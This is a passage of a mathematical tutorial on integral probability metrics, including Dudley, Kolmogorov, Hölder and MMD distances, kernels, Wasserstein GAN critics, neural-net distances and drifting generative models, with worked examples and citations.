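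For the pair on {0, 1} and {0, 1 + h}, let L be the maximum slope. The function's values can then differ by at most 2(1 − L), so the largest possible drop between 1 and 1 + h is the smaller of Lh and 2(1 − L). This is greatest when the two are equal, at L = 2/(h + 2), and the distance is half the drop, h/(h + 2). It is close to the Wasserstein-1 distance, h/2, when h is small, and approaches the bounded-class distance, 1, as h grows.

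Sriperumbudur and colleagues use the two Lipschitz distances to bound total variation from below, since they cannot estimate it directly. If W is the Wasserstein-1 distance and β the Dudley distance, twice the total variation is at least Wβ/(W − β). One can compute both W and β from samples by linear programming. In the example, W = h/2 and β = h/(h + 2), so the bound equals 1 for every h, which is exactly twice the total variation.

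*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes that the Dudley and Wasserstein-1 distances agree up to a constant factor on a fixed bounded set. If the set has diameter D, one can shift any 1-Lipschitz function so that its values lie between −D/2 and D/2, then divide it by 1 + D/2 to put it in the Dudley class. So W is at most (1 + D/2)β. Colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, have a diameter of about 111, so W can be about 56 times β. This happens when one distribution puts all its mass on an all-black image and the other puts all its mass on an all-white one.

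### Half-line indicators

Each test function of the Kolmogorov distance is the indicator of a half-line, equal to 1 up to some threshold t and 0 beyond it. These functions separate distributions on the real line because their averages are the values of the cumulative distribution function, which determines the distribution.

Because these functions jump, the Kolmogorov distance has some of the same trouble as total variation. Point masses at 0 and 1/n are at Kolmogorov distance 1, and the pair on {0, 1} and {0, 1 + h} is at distance ½ for every h. Gibbs and Su note that stretching or squeezing the line leaves the distance unchanged as long as the points stay in the same order, so the distance does not depend on how far apart the points are.

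But the class is small enough that an empirical distribution does approach its target, because a single threshold cannot pick out a thousand scattered data points as a function with a thousand spikes can. Gibbs and Su compare a binomial count, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with its normal limit. The Kolmogorov distance goes to zero as the number of trials grows, but the total variation is always 1 because one distribution is discrete and the other continuous.

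Convergence in Kolmogorov distance always implies weak convergence. The converse holds when the limit has a density, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the density is at most C. Replace the jump at t by a straight descent over a width ε, which has slope 1/ε. The averages of this gentler function differ by at most W/ε, and the replacement itself introduces an error of at most Cε/2. The best choice of ε gives

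Kolmogorov distance ≤ √(2CW).

For a standard normal target, C is about 0.4, so a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.01 limits the Kolmogorov distance to about 0.09. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) uses a bound of this kind to turn Wasserstein results about normal and exponential limits into Kolmogorov ones. The bound fails for the generator that turns every dry day into 0.1 mm of drizzle, because real rainfall has a positive probability of being exactly zero. If 60 per cent of days are dry, the Wasserstein-1 distance is only 0.06 mm but the Kolmogorov distance is 0.6.

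### Hölder balls

Hölder balls offer a dial between rough and smooth test functions. Schreuder (2020), in *Bounding the expectation of the supremum of empirical processes*, defines them for any order α > 0. Let m be the largest whole number strictly below α. The Hölder norm of f adds the largest absolute value reached by f or any of its derivatives up to order m to the smallest constant K for which every m-th derivative g satisfies

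|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ K·‖x − y‖^(α − m).

The Hölder ball of radius L contains the functions whose Hölder norm is at most L. For α = 2, every function in the ball is bounded and has bounded, Lipschitz first derivatives.

For α = 1 and L = 1, the norm is the largest value plus the largest slope, so the ball is the Dudley class. Schreuder describes it as the class of 1-Lipschitz functions and its IPM as the Wasserstein-1 distance. Under the stated definition, this is true only up to a constant, because the norm also limits the values of f.

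Orders below 1 give small displacements more weight. In the running example, the distance is h^α/(2 + h^α) for any order α up to 1. With h = 0.0001, this is about 0.00005 for α = 1 and about 0.005 for α = ½. Stéphanovitch (2025), in *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold*, reports a corresponding effect for data on a low-dimensional surface, where the IPM at low orders is very sensitive to a misaligned surface and less sensitive to errors in how probability is spread along it.

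Smoothness orders above 1 make the distance less sensitive to fine detail. Let P be a point mass at 0, and let Q put ½ on each of −h and h. The Wasserstein-1 distance is h. But if the derivative of each test function f has slope at most 1, then f(0) differs from the average of f(−h) and f(h) by at most h²/2. With h = 0.01, the distance drops from 0.01 to at most 0.00005. The benefit of smoother balls is that they need fewer samples.

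On a closed and bounded set, every Hölder ball of positive radius separates distributions, and its IPM goes to zero exactly when a sequence converges weakly. Weak convergence implies that the IPM goes to zero because both of Müller's conditions hold. For the converse, any polynomial multiplied by a small enough positive constant belongs to the ball, so if the IPM goes to zero, the averages of all polynomials converge. The averages of all continuous functions then converge too, because polynomials approximate every continuous function on such a set. Zhang and colleagues state this argument for any class whose combinations approximate the bounded continuous functions.

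The norm limits the lower derivatives as well as the highest, which matters because the distance can otherwise be infinite. The Zolotarev metrics, which *Directional differentiability for supremum-type functionals* (2019) lists among its examples, restrict only the highest derivative. At order 2, their class contains f(x) = cx for every constant c, so the distance is infinite unless P and Q have the same mean. This is the same scaling problem that the continuous functions have, but limited to linear functions.

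The table collects the properties of each class, with values for P on {0, 1} and Q on {0, 1 + h}.

| Test functions | Distance | Separates distributions? | Convergence in it, compared with weak convergence | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded continuous, no common bound | 0 or ∞ | Yes | Far stronger: the sequence must eventually equal its limit | ∞ |
| Values between −1 and 1, continuous or not | Twice the total variation | Yes | Stronger | 1 |
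| 1-Lipschitz | Wasserstein-1 | Yes, given finite first moments | Equivalent on bounded sets; elsewhere first moments must converge too | h/2 |
| Largest value plus largest slope at most 1 | Dudley | Yes | Equivalent | h/(h + 2) |
| Half-line indicators | Kolmogorov | Yes, on the real line | Stronger; equivalent if the limit has a density | ½ |
| Hölder ball of order α, radius 1 | Hölder IPM | Yes, on closed bounded sets | Equivalent on closed bounded sets | h^α/(2 + h^α) for α ≤ 1 |

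## Kernel test functions and maximum mean discrepancy

Computing the Wasserstein-1 or Dudley distance between two samples means solving a linear program with a constraint for every pair of points. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is an IPM that needs no optimisation, because the supremum over its function class, which is defined by a kernel, has an explicit formula.

### A kernel as a similarity score

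A kernel k gives any two points x and y a number k(x, y) that measures how alike they are. The best-known example is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)).

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when x = y and falls towards 0 as the points move apart, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth σ. With σ = 1, its value is 0.607 for points at distance 1 and 0.135 for points at distance 2.

A kernel must be symmetric, and for any points x₁, …, xₙ and any weights c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j must be at least zero. Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, explain that this condition holds exactly when k(x, y) is the inner product of two lists of features, φ(x) and φ(y). For points with two coordinates, they give the example

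φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂), for which φ(x)·φ(y) = (x·y)².

If x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), then x·y = 5 and the kernel value is 5² = 25. The feature lists are (1, 4, 2√2) and (9, 1, 3√2), and their inner product is also 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. The first calculation doesn't use the features, which saves a lot of work in high dimensions. For an image of 12,288 numbers, the list of degree-two features has about 75 million entries, while computing x·y takes only 12,288 multiplications. The Gaussian kernel has an infinitely long feature list, but its value can still be computed with a single exponential.

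### The function space of a kernel

To build a test function, place copies of the kernel at some points and add them with weights:

f(x) = a₁k(x₁, x) + … + aₙk(xₙ, x).

With the Gaussian kernel, f is a sum of bumps, and those with negative weights are upside down. Its squared norm ‖f‖² is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j. The condition on kernels ensures that this sum is never negative. If g is another such function, with weights bⱼ at points yⱼ, the inner product ⟨f, g⟩ is the sum of aᵢbⱼk(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all i and j. These functions and their limits form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. MMD's function class is the unit ball of this space, which contains all f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1.

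"Reproducing" refers to what happens when g is a single copy of the kernel placed at x, written k(x, ·). The inner product is then

⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩ = a₁k(x₁, x) + … + aₙk(xₙ, x) = f(x).

So evaluating f at a point is the same as taking an inner product. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms, which limits how steep f can be:

|f(x) − f(y)| = |⟨f, k(x, ·) − k(y, ·)⟩| ≤ ‖f‖·√(k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y)).

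For the Gaussian kernel, the square root is at most ‖x − y‖/σ, and the same argument shows that |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖. Every function in the unit ball therefore takes values between −1 and 1 and has slope at most 1/σ, so the Gaussian MMD is at most the Wasserstein-1 distance divided by σ, and at most twice the total variation. Both of Müller's conditions hold, so the Gaussian MMD goes to zero whenever a sequence of distributions converges weakly.

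### From a supremum to three averages

The mean embedding of P is the function μ_P(t) = E_P k(X, t), the average similarity between t and a random draw from P. Averaging both sides of the reproducing property gives E_P f = ⟨f, μ_P⟩, and so

E_P f − E_Q f = ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩.

Among functions f with norm at most 1, this inner product is largest when f points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q, where it equals ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. MMD is therefore the distance between the two mean embeddings. The embeddings exist if √k(x, x) has a finite average under both distributions. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) shows that this condition holds for every distribution exactly when the kernel is bounded.

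Squaring the norm gives ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩. Each inner product is an average of kernel values. For example, ⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩ is the average of μ_Q under P, which is E k(X, Y). With X and X′ drawn independently from P, and Y and Y′ from Q,

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y).

The squared MMD is thus the average similarity within each distribution, added together, minus twice the average similarity between them.

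In the earlier example, P − Q is 0.1, −0.1 and 0 at the points 0, 1 and 2. With σ = 1, the squared MMD is 0.01 + 0.01 − 2·0.01·0.607 = 0.0079, so the MMD is 0.089, slightly below the Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.1. For P on {0, 1} and Q on {0, 1 + h}, the MMD is ½√(2 − 2exp(−h²/2)). This is close to the Wasserstein-1 distance h/2 when h is small, but levels off at 0.71 as h grows.

The formula also makes squared MMD an excess risk. Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, work with a loss that grades a learned distribution Q against a single data point x:

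S(Q, x) = E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(Y, x).

If x comes from P, the average loss is E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y). Its minimum is −E k(X, X′), reached when Q = P, and the excess over this minimum is the squared MMD. Q = P also minimizes the average of −log q(x), for which the excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but that loss requires Q to have a density and the kernel loss does not.

### The witness function

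The best test function is proportional to μ_P − μ_Q:

f*(t) ∝ E k(X, t) − E k(Y, t).

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, plot the witness function for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, using 20,000 samples and a bandwidth of 0.5. The function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

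A smooth witness can also be far from zero where the distributions agree. In the three-point example, its values at 0, 1 and 2 are 0.44, −0.44 and −0.53. P and Q have the same probability at 2, but the witness is lowest there because 2 is close to 1, where Q has more probability, and far from 0, where P has more. The size of the witness at a point therefore only roughly indicates how much P and Q differ there.

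### Estimating MMD by hand

Given m points from P and n points from Q, the simplest estimate replaces each of the three averages with an average over all pairs in the samples. This includes pairs that match a point with itself, whose similarity is as high as possible, so the estimated squared MMD is too large on average. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) describes the estimate as biased but consistent, since the error disappears as the samples grow. Gretton and colleagues also give an unbiased version, which leaves out the self-pairs:

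(1/(m(m − 1)))·Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/(n(n − 1)))·Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(mn))·Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums run over i ≠ j, and the third over all i and j.

Suppose the samples are {0, 1} and {1, 2}, and σ = 1. Each sample has one pair of distinct points, with similarity 0.607. The four similarities between the samples are 0.607, 0.135, 1 and 0.607, with average 0.587. The unbiased estimate is

0.607 + 0.607 − 2·0.587 = 0.039.

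Including self-pairs raises each within-sample average to (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803 and the estimate to 0.432, about eleven times its value without them.

The unbiased estimate can be negative, although squared MMD cannot. If both samples are {0, 1}, the unbiased estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2·0.803 = −0.393, while the biased estimate is exactly zero. When P = Q, the unbiased estimate must average zero, so it has to be negative some of the time. Both estimates take time proportional to (m + n)², and Gretton and colleagues offer a less precise alternative whose running time grows only linearly. Because the calculation uses only kernel values, it also works for graphs and strings if a kernel has been defined for them.

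### Characteristic kernels

MMD is zero for two different distributions if their mean embeddings coincide. A kernel is characteristic if this never happens, which makes its MMD a metric. The constant kernel k(x, y) = C is not characteristic, because its squared MMD is C + C − 2C = 0 for every pair of distributions. With k(x, y) = x·y, the MMD is the distance between the means. Sriperumbudur and colleagues also show that the MMD for the kernel (1 + x·y)² is zero whenever the means and covariances agree.

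The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. It depends only on x − y, and the squared MMD of any bounded, continuous kernel of this kind can be written as

MMD²(P, Q) = ∫ |φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|² dΛ(ω).

Here φ_P(ω) is the average of e^{iω·x} under P, which combines the averages of cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) in one complex number. The values of φ_P at all frequencies ω together determine P. Λ is the weight that the kernel gives to each frequency. For the Gaussian kernel, Λ is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/σ, so every frequency has positive weight and any difference between φ_P and φ_Q adds to the distance. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that a kernel that depends only on x − y is characteristic exactly when no region of frequencies has zero weight. The kernel cos(x − y) uses a single frequency, so it gives distance zero between point masses at 0 and 2π.

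Even a characteristic kernel can assign a tiny distance to two very different distributions, because the Gaussian weight shrinks quickly at high frequencies. Let P be a standard normal with density p, and let Q have the density p(x)(1 + sin νx), which adds ripples of frequency ν. With σ = 1, the MMD is about 0.32 for ν = 1 but only 0.008 for ν = 5, while the total variation is about 0.3 in both cases. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any positive distance. With finite samples, sampling noise can easily hide a difference as small as the one at ν = 5.

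### What the cubic kernel measures

One polynomial kernel matters especially for generative models, because the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a standard image score, is based on it. For points with d coordinates, it is

k(x, y) = (1 + x·y/d)³.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, derive an exact formula for its MMD. Write u = x·y/d and expand the kernel as 1 + 3u + 3u² + u³. The squared MMD of a sum of kernels is the sum of their squared MMDs, so we can treat the four terms separately:

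- The constant 1 contributes nothing.
- The term 3u is 3/d times the kernel x·y, so it contributes 3/d times the squared distance between the means.
- For 3u², note that (x·y)² is the sum of (xᵢxⱼ)(yᵢyⱼ) over all i and j. This is an inner product between the table of pairwise products of x and the same table for y, so the term compares the averages of these tables.
- The term u³ does the same with products of three coordinates.

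Let M₂ be the table of averages E[XᵢXⱼ] and M₃ the table of averages E[XᵢXⱼXₗ]. If both distributions have finite third moments, then

MMD² = (3/d)‖Δmean‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖²,

where Δ is the difference between P and Q, and each squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries.

The squared MMD is a sum of three non-negative terms, so it is zero exactly when the means, second moments and third moments all match. Chen (2026) points out in *What FID Hides* that KID is then also zero, apart from sampling error. For example, a standard normal and a coin toss that gives −1 or 1 both have mean 0, second moment 1 and third moment 0, so their cubic-kernel distance is zero. Their fourth moments differ (3 and 1), but the kernel contains no fourth power. The Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives them an MMD of 0.21. A higher-degree polynomial kernel has the same problem as the cubic one, since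 different distributions can match in any finite number of moments.

The weights also favour some differences over others. Suppose d = 2,048 and every coordinate's mean changes by 0.1. The first term is (3/2,048)·2,048·0.01 = 0.03. Suppose instead that the coordinates are independent with mean zero, and only their variances change, each by 0.1. Only 2,048 of the roughly four million entries of M₂ then change, and the second term is about 0.000015. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski warn against judging what a test can detect from the weights alone, because detection also depends on the size of the moments and on sampling noise.

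### Bandwidth

The Gaussian kernel responds to every difference in principle, but its bandwidth determines which differences dominate. If σ is much larger than the distances between points, we can expand the kernel as

k(x, y) = 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²) + ‖x − y‖⁴/(8σ⁴) − …

The constant cancels in the squared MMD, as before. For the second term we need three average squared distances. Within P the average is 2·tr Σ_P, where tr Σ_P is the sum of the coordinates' variances. Within Q it is 2·tr Σ_Q, and between P and Q it is ‖Δmean‖² + tr Σ_P + tr Σ_Q. The variances cancel too, which leaves

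MMD² ≈ ‖Δmean‖²/σ².

Differences in covariance appear only in the next term, which is proportional to 1/σ⁴. With a wide bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel therefore mainly compares means.

For example, at kernel bandwidth σ = 1, moving the mean of a standard normal to 1 gives a squared MMD of 0.177 from the original distribution, about twice the 0.094 from raising its standard deviation to 2 instead. At σ = 10, the values are 0.0097 and 0.0006, a ratio of 16.

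A very narrow bandwidth causes a different problem. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that if the kernel is rescaled to keep its integral at 1, the squared MMD approaches the integral of (p − q)² as σ shrinks, which is a reasonable comparison of two known densities. But in a finite sample, a very small σ gives nearly all pairs of distinct points a similarity close to zero. For two samples with no repeated or shared points, the unscaled biased estimate approaches 1/m + 1/n and the unbiased one approaches 0. As with total variation, these values do not depend on where the points are.

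The median heuristic, a common choice, sets the bandwidth σ to the median distance between points. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tested it on music and audio embeddings, with 780 embeddings in each sample. They compared each sample with an independent one that they had either shifted or rotated about its mean. The rotation was at least as large as the shift, measured by transport distance. With the median bandwidth, the test detected the shift in all 20 runs but the rotation in at most 4. With σ² between 0.05 and 0.1 times the median squared distance, it detected the rotation in at least 18 runs and the shift in all 20. With σ² at 0.01 times the median squared distance, it detected even the shift in at most 4 runs.

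Mixing several bandwidths avoids relying on a single one. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) train generators with MMD in *Demystifying MMD GANs* and prefer the rational quadratic kernel, (1 + ‖x − y‖²/(2α))^(−α), which is a weighted mixture of Gaussian kernels of different widths. Like a Gaussian kernel, it is characteristic, but it falls off much more slowly with distance.

### Energy distance

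The energy distance has no bandwidth at all. Its square is

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

which is the squared MMD for the kernel k(x, y) = ‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖. To check this, put the kernel into the three averages: the terms in ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ cancel, and only the distances between points remain. (Bottou and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the kernel, which gives half of the squared distance as they define it.) They also prove that the squared energy distance is at most twice the Wasserstein-1 distance, with equality for two point masses.

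Replacing each distance ‖x − y‖ with ‖x − y‖^β gives another MMD with a characteristic kernel for any β between 0 and 2. At β = 2 the variances cancel, as they do in the wide-bandwidth expansion, and the result depends only on the means.

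## Neural-network test functions and the training of generators

MMD has a formula for its witness function. The Wasserstein-1 distance has none, and solving a linear program after every small change to a generator would take far too long. A GAN can instead train a second neural network, the critic, to approximate the witness. If the critic f has weights w and the generator G has weights θ, training looks for

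min over θ of max over w of (E_P f_w(X) − E f_w(G_θ(z))).

The inner maximum is an IPM between the target distribution P and the learned distribution Q if the critic's function class is symmetric. That class contains every function the network can compute with its allowed weights. Training alternates between maximizing over the critic and minimizing over the generator, and solves neither problem exactly.

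### One round of Wasserstein GAN training

With the default settings of Arjovsky and colleagues, one round has four steps:

1. Draw 64 training images and 64 noise vectors, and turn the noise into images with the generator.
2. Compute the critic's average on the real images minus its average on the generated ones, and change w slightly in the direction that raises this difference.
3. Clip the critic's weights: set any weight above 0.01 to 0.01, and any weight below −0.01 to −0.01.
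4. After doing steps 1 to 3 five times, hold the critic fixed, draw 64 new noise vectors, and change θ slightly in the direction that raises the critic's average on generated images.

The last step holds the critic fixed even though the witness changes whenever the generator does. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this still gives the correct gradient when the critic is a true witness f. The gradient of the Wasserstein-1 distance with respect to θ is then −E ∇_θ f(G_θ(z)), provided that the gradient and this expectation both exist.

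Suppose P puts all its probability at 0, the generator always outputs θ > 0, and the critic is f(x) = wx. The critic's mean under P minus its mean under the generator is −wθ. The critic steps increase this difference by lowering w to −0.01, the lower clipping limit, where the difference is 0.01·θ. The generator step then reduces the difference by moving θ towards 0. The Wasserstein-1 distance is θ, so the difference for the clipped critic is 0.01 times that distance.

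The critic takes several training steps per round because a generator trained for long against a fixed critic would put all its output where that critic's value is highest. Arjovsky and colleagues say this causes mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image, and argue that training the critic to its optimum prevents it.

### Two ways to limit the critic's slope

Clipping limits the critic's slope to at most K, but K depends on the architecture and is usually unknown. The critic's value approximates K times the Wasserstein-1 distance, so its scale is also unknown.

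The limit on the slope is also hard to control in deep networks. If a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs and no weight exceeds 0.01 in size, the layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 100·0.01 = 1. With 50 inputs and outputs, the factor is at most ½, so twelve such layers have a slope of at most about 0.0002. With 200 inputs and outputs, the factor is at most 2 per layer, which allows a slope of up to 4,096 over twelve layers. Arjovsky and colleagues call clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint", but they kept it because it was simple and already worked well.

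In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) trained twelve-layer networks with clipping limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. In every case, the gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. They also found that clipped critics learned very simple functions on small artificial datasets and missed the finer structure of the data, even when trained to the optimum.

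Their alternative is a gradient penalty. A differentiable function on the whole space is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its gradient has length at most 1 everywhere, so they train the critic to minimise

E f(G(z)) − E f(X) + 10·E(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)².

Each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one. The motivation is that a witness has slope exactly 1 along the lines on which an optimal transport plan moves probability. But the algorithm pairs images at random, so most of its lines do not belong to that plan, and a witness may be flatter along them.

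*On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) therefore penalises only slopes above 1, which is closer to the definition of a 1-Lipschitz function. The paper reports that training is more stable and depends less on the size of the penalty. Gulrajani and colleagues had found the two-sided penalty slightly better in early trials, but did not investigate this fully.

Gulrajani and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on 200 randomly chosen architectures, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. They measured image quality with the Inception score, where higher is better. With the penalty, 189 architectures scored above 5, compared with 42 for the original GAN objective. Where both methods worked, the images were of similar quality, so the main benefit was reliability.

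### The critic's value as a lower bound

The Wasserstein-1 distance is a supremum over all 1-Lipschitz functions, so any single 1-Lipschitz critic f satisfies

E_P f − E_Q f ≤ W(P, Q).

An under-trained critic is one function in the 1-Lipschitz class, and usually not the best one. A fully trained critic attains at most the supremum over the functions its architecture can represent, which may be only a small part of that class. Either critic's value is therefore a lower bound on the supremum over the whole class. If the critic is clipped, it is K-Lipschitz, and dividing its value by K gives the lower bound.

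The bound can be 0 even when the Wasserstein-1 distance is large. For example, a critic restricted to f(x) = wx compares only the means of the two distributions, so it gives 0 when the means are equal, however long it trains. A falling critic value may therefore mean either that the generator has improved or that the critic has failed to detect the remaining difference.

With a gradient penalty, even the lower bound can fail, because the penalty discourages steep slopes without forbidding them. Suppose P is a point mass at 0 and Q is a point mass at 2. Training a critic of the form f(x) = −sx then means choosing s to maximise 2s − 10(s − 1)², which gives s = 1.1. The critic's difference is 2.2, although the true distance is 2.

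Learning the critic from a finite sample adds another error. Bińkowski and colleagues show that it biases the generator's gradient relative to the one that the best possible critic would give, although the gradient is correct on average for a fixed critic.

### The neural-net distance

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, study the distance that a critic network can actually measure. Let D_v be a network with p parameters v and outputs between 0 and 1. The neural-net distance is

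d_NN(P, Q) = sup over v of |E_P D_v − E_Q D_v|.

This is an IPM whose function class is a set of networks. Suppose that the parameters lie in a ball of radius 1, and that changing them by a distance r changes the output by at most L·r for every input. Arora and colleagues prove that there is a constant c such that, if each sample has

n ≥ c·p·log(Lp/ε)/ε²

points, the distance between the two samples is within ε of the distance between the distributions, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p). They prove a version for the original GAN's logarithmic loss too.

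The proof replaces the infinitely many critics with a finite set:

1. Choose a finite set of parameter vectors such that every v is within ε/(8L) of one of them. A set of about (16L/ε)^p vectors is enough.
2. For any one critic in this set, the average over n independent points differs from the true average by more than ε/4 with probability at most 2·exp(−nε²/8).
3. Multiply this probability by the size of the set. The logarithm of the size grows like p·log(L/ε), so a sample of the stated size makes the product tiny. All the chosen critics are then accurate at once.
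4. Take any other critic and its nearest neighbour in the set. Their outputs differ by at most ε/8 everywhere, so replacing one with the other changes each average by at most ε/8. The total error is at most ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8 = ε/2.
5. Do the same for the other distribution. The two errors add up to at most ε.

The argument covers all critics at once, and the part of it that concerns the data does not involve the generator. It therefore still applies after a generator has trained on the same data, as long as the generated sample is fresh.

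The Wasserstein-1 distance has no such guarantee. Arora and colleagues consider a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each coordinate. In high dimensions, independent draws are almost always about √2 apart, so two samples from the same Gaussian are at a Wasserstein-1 distance of at least 1.1 unless the sample size is exponential in d.

### A generator with few distinct outputs

The first four steps of the proof also apply to P and its empirical distribution Pₙ. For every critic in the class, the averages under P and Pₙ differ by at most ε/2, so d_NN(P, Pₙ) ≤ ε. A generator that outputs only these n points, each with probability 1/n, therefore gets an almost perfect score. In the Gaussian example, its Wasserstein-1 distance from the target is still above 1.

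A critic network with p parameters can represent too few distinct functions to pick up the details of a large sample. This explains both the favourable sample bound and the critic's failure to detect missing variety. Training the critic on more data does not help, because it does not add to the functions the network can represent. Arjovsky and colleagues' argument that an optimal critic prevents mode collapse therefore does not hold in general for critics of limited size.

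"Few" here means few compared with a number exponential in the dimension. For a million parameters, L = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the covering argument requires about 10 billion points. Most image datasets contain far fewer, so the theorem guarantees little about the training error of such a critic. However, the argument shows only that this many points are enough, and a generator with far fewer outputs may also pass. Arora and colleagues cite a follow-up experiment by Arora and Zhang that found a lack of diversity in practice.

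### Why even one neuron separates distributions

Zhang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with this. On a compact set, single neurons are enough to distinguish any two different distributions, because weighted sums of neurons can approximate every continuous function. So a generator with finitely many outputs cannot be at distance exactly zero from a continuous target, even when the critic is a single neuron.

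For the rectified neuron max(w·x + b, 0), the weights can stay within a ball of radius 1, because scaling the weights only scales the output. On a compact set, the resulting distance, like the Wasserstein-1 distance, goes to zero exactly when a sequence of distributions converges weakly. Sigmoid or tanh neurons with bounded weights cannot approximate some continuous functions.

Both results can hold because a distance can be positive, as separation requires, and still be below ε, as the few-point argument requires. Let P be uniform on [0, 1], and let Q put equal probability on the midpoints of 100 equal intervals. Suppose each critic is a single rectified neuron with slope at most 1. The largest difference between a critic's mean under P and its mean under Q is 1/80,000, which occurs when the neuron starts to rise at one of the midpoints. This distance is positive, as Zhang and colleagues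 require, but it is so small that a generator with only 100 outputs gets an almost perfect score.

The Wasserstein-1 distance in this example is 0.0025, which is 200 times larger. Its witness is a zigzag function equal to the distance to the nearest midpoint. A weighted sum of 200 neurons, plus a constant, can produce this function, with one weight of −1 and the others equal to 2 or −2. A critic large enough to contain that sum would give the full distance.

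Zhang and colleagues turn this into a general bound. If a function g is a constant plus a weighted sum of critics, then

|E_P g − E_Q g| ≤ (sum of the absolute weights)·d_F(P, Q).

A larger network can represent g with smaller weights, so the distance it defines gives a tighter bound on g. This explains why larger critics help even though a single neuron separates distributions.

In high dimensions, the sums need very large weights. When each test function is a single rectified neuron and the data lie in the d-dimensional unit ball, Zhang and colleagues bound the Dudley distance by roughly d_F^(2/(d + 3)), where d_F is the neural distance. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a neural distance of one millionth gives a bound of 0.001 when d = 1, but 0.76 when d = 100.

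### Generators trained on MMD

A generator can also minimise MMD with a fixed kernel, which needs no critic. The gradient of the squared MMD moves each generated sample x in the direction

E_P ∇ₓk(x, Y) − E_Q ∇ₓk(x, Y′).

This is the gradient of the MMD witness, up to a positive factor, so each sample moves in the direction that increases the witness fastest, as in a Wasserstein GAN. For the Gaussian kernel, ∇ₓk(x, y) = k(x, y)(y − x)/σ². Data points attract the sample, other generated points repel it, and both forces fade quickly at large distances.

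Bińkowski and colleagues report that generators trained with a fixed-kernel MMD struggle with complex images. Pixel distances are a poor measure of whether two pictures look alike, and a generator can exploit the weaknesses of any fixed set of features. Their MMD GAN therefore passes images through a network trained to make the MMD large, with a gradient penalty on the witness function. It matched the performance of a Wasserstein GAN with a smaller critic, because the kernel handles part of the comparison between real and generated images. However, the network and the generator must be trained in alternation, which a fixed kernel avoids.

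### Drifting models

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, keep the attraction and repulsion but change how the forces are computed. Their drifting field at a generated sample x is

V(x) = E_P[k(x, Y)(Y − x)] / E_P k(x, Y) − E_Q[k(x, Y′)(Y′ − x)] / E_Q k(x, Y′).

Each training step draws a batch of generated and real samples, computes V at every generated sample x, and trains the generator with a squared-error loss to output x + V(x) instead of x. The trained generator makes an image in a single pass.

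Deng and colleagues describe MMD as related to a special case of their field. With a Gaussian kernel, removing the two denominators from the field leaves the MMD direction, up to the factor 1/σ². The denominators turn each force into a weighted average of displacements, so the forces no longer vanish when all the points are far away. Suppose σ = 1, the only data point is at 5 and the only generated point is at 0. The MMD direction has size 5·e^(−12.5), about 0.00002, while V has size 5, the distance to the data.

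Deng and colleagues also compute the field on features from a frozen, pretrained image encoder, at several scales and positions in the image. They rescale the field to a standard size so that the steps don't shrink. For guidance, a technique that strengthens the features of the requested class, they add real images of random classes to the repelling points. The table shows how these changes affect FID (lower is better) on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels.

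| Training method | FID |
|---|---|
| MMD on the codes of an autoencoder (latent space) | 214.6 |
| The same type of field on encoder features | 18.61 |
| With rescaling and guidance added | 10.72 |
| With normalised kernels added | 8.46 |

Most of the improvement comes from the features. A field without the denominators already reaches 10.72, so the 214.6 that Deng and colleagues got from their own reimplementation of an older method mainly reflects the space in which that method measures similarity. Drifting also did not work on ImageNet without an encoder. With a better encoder, a larger generator and longer training, it reached 1.54.

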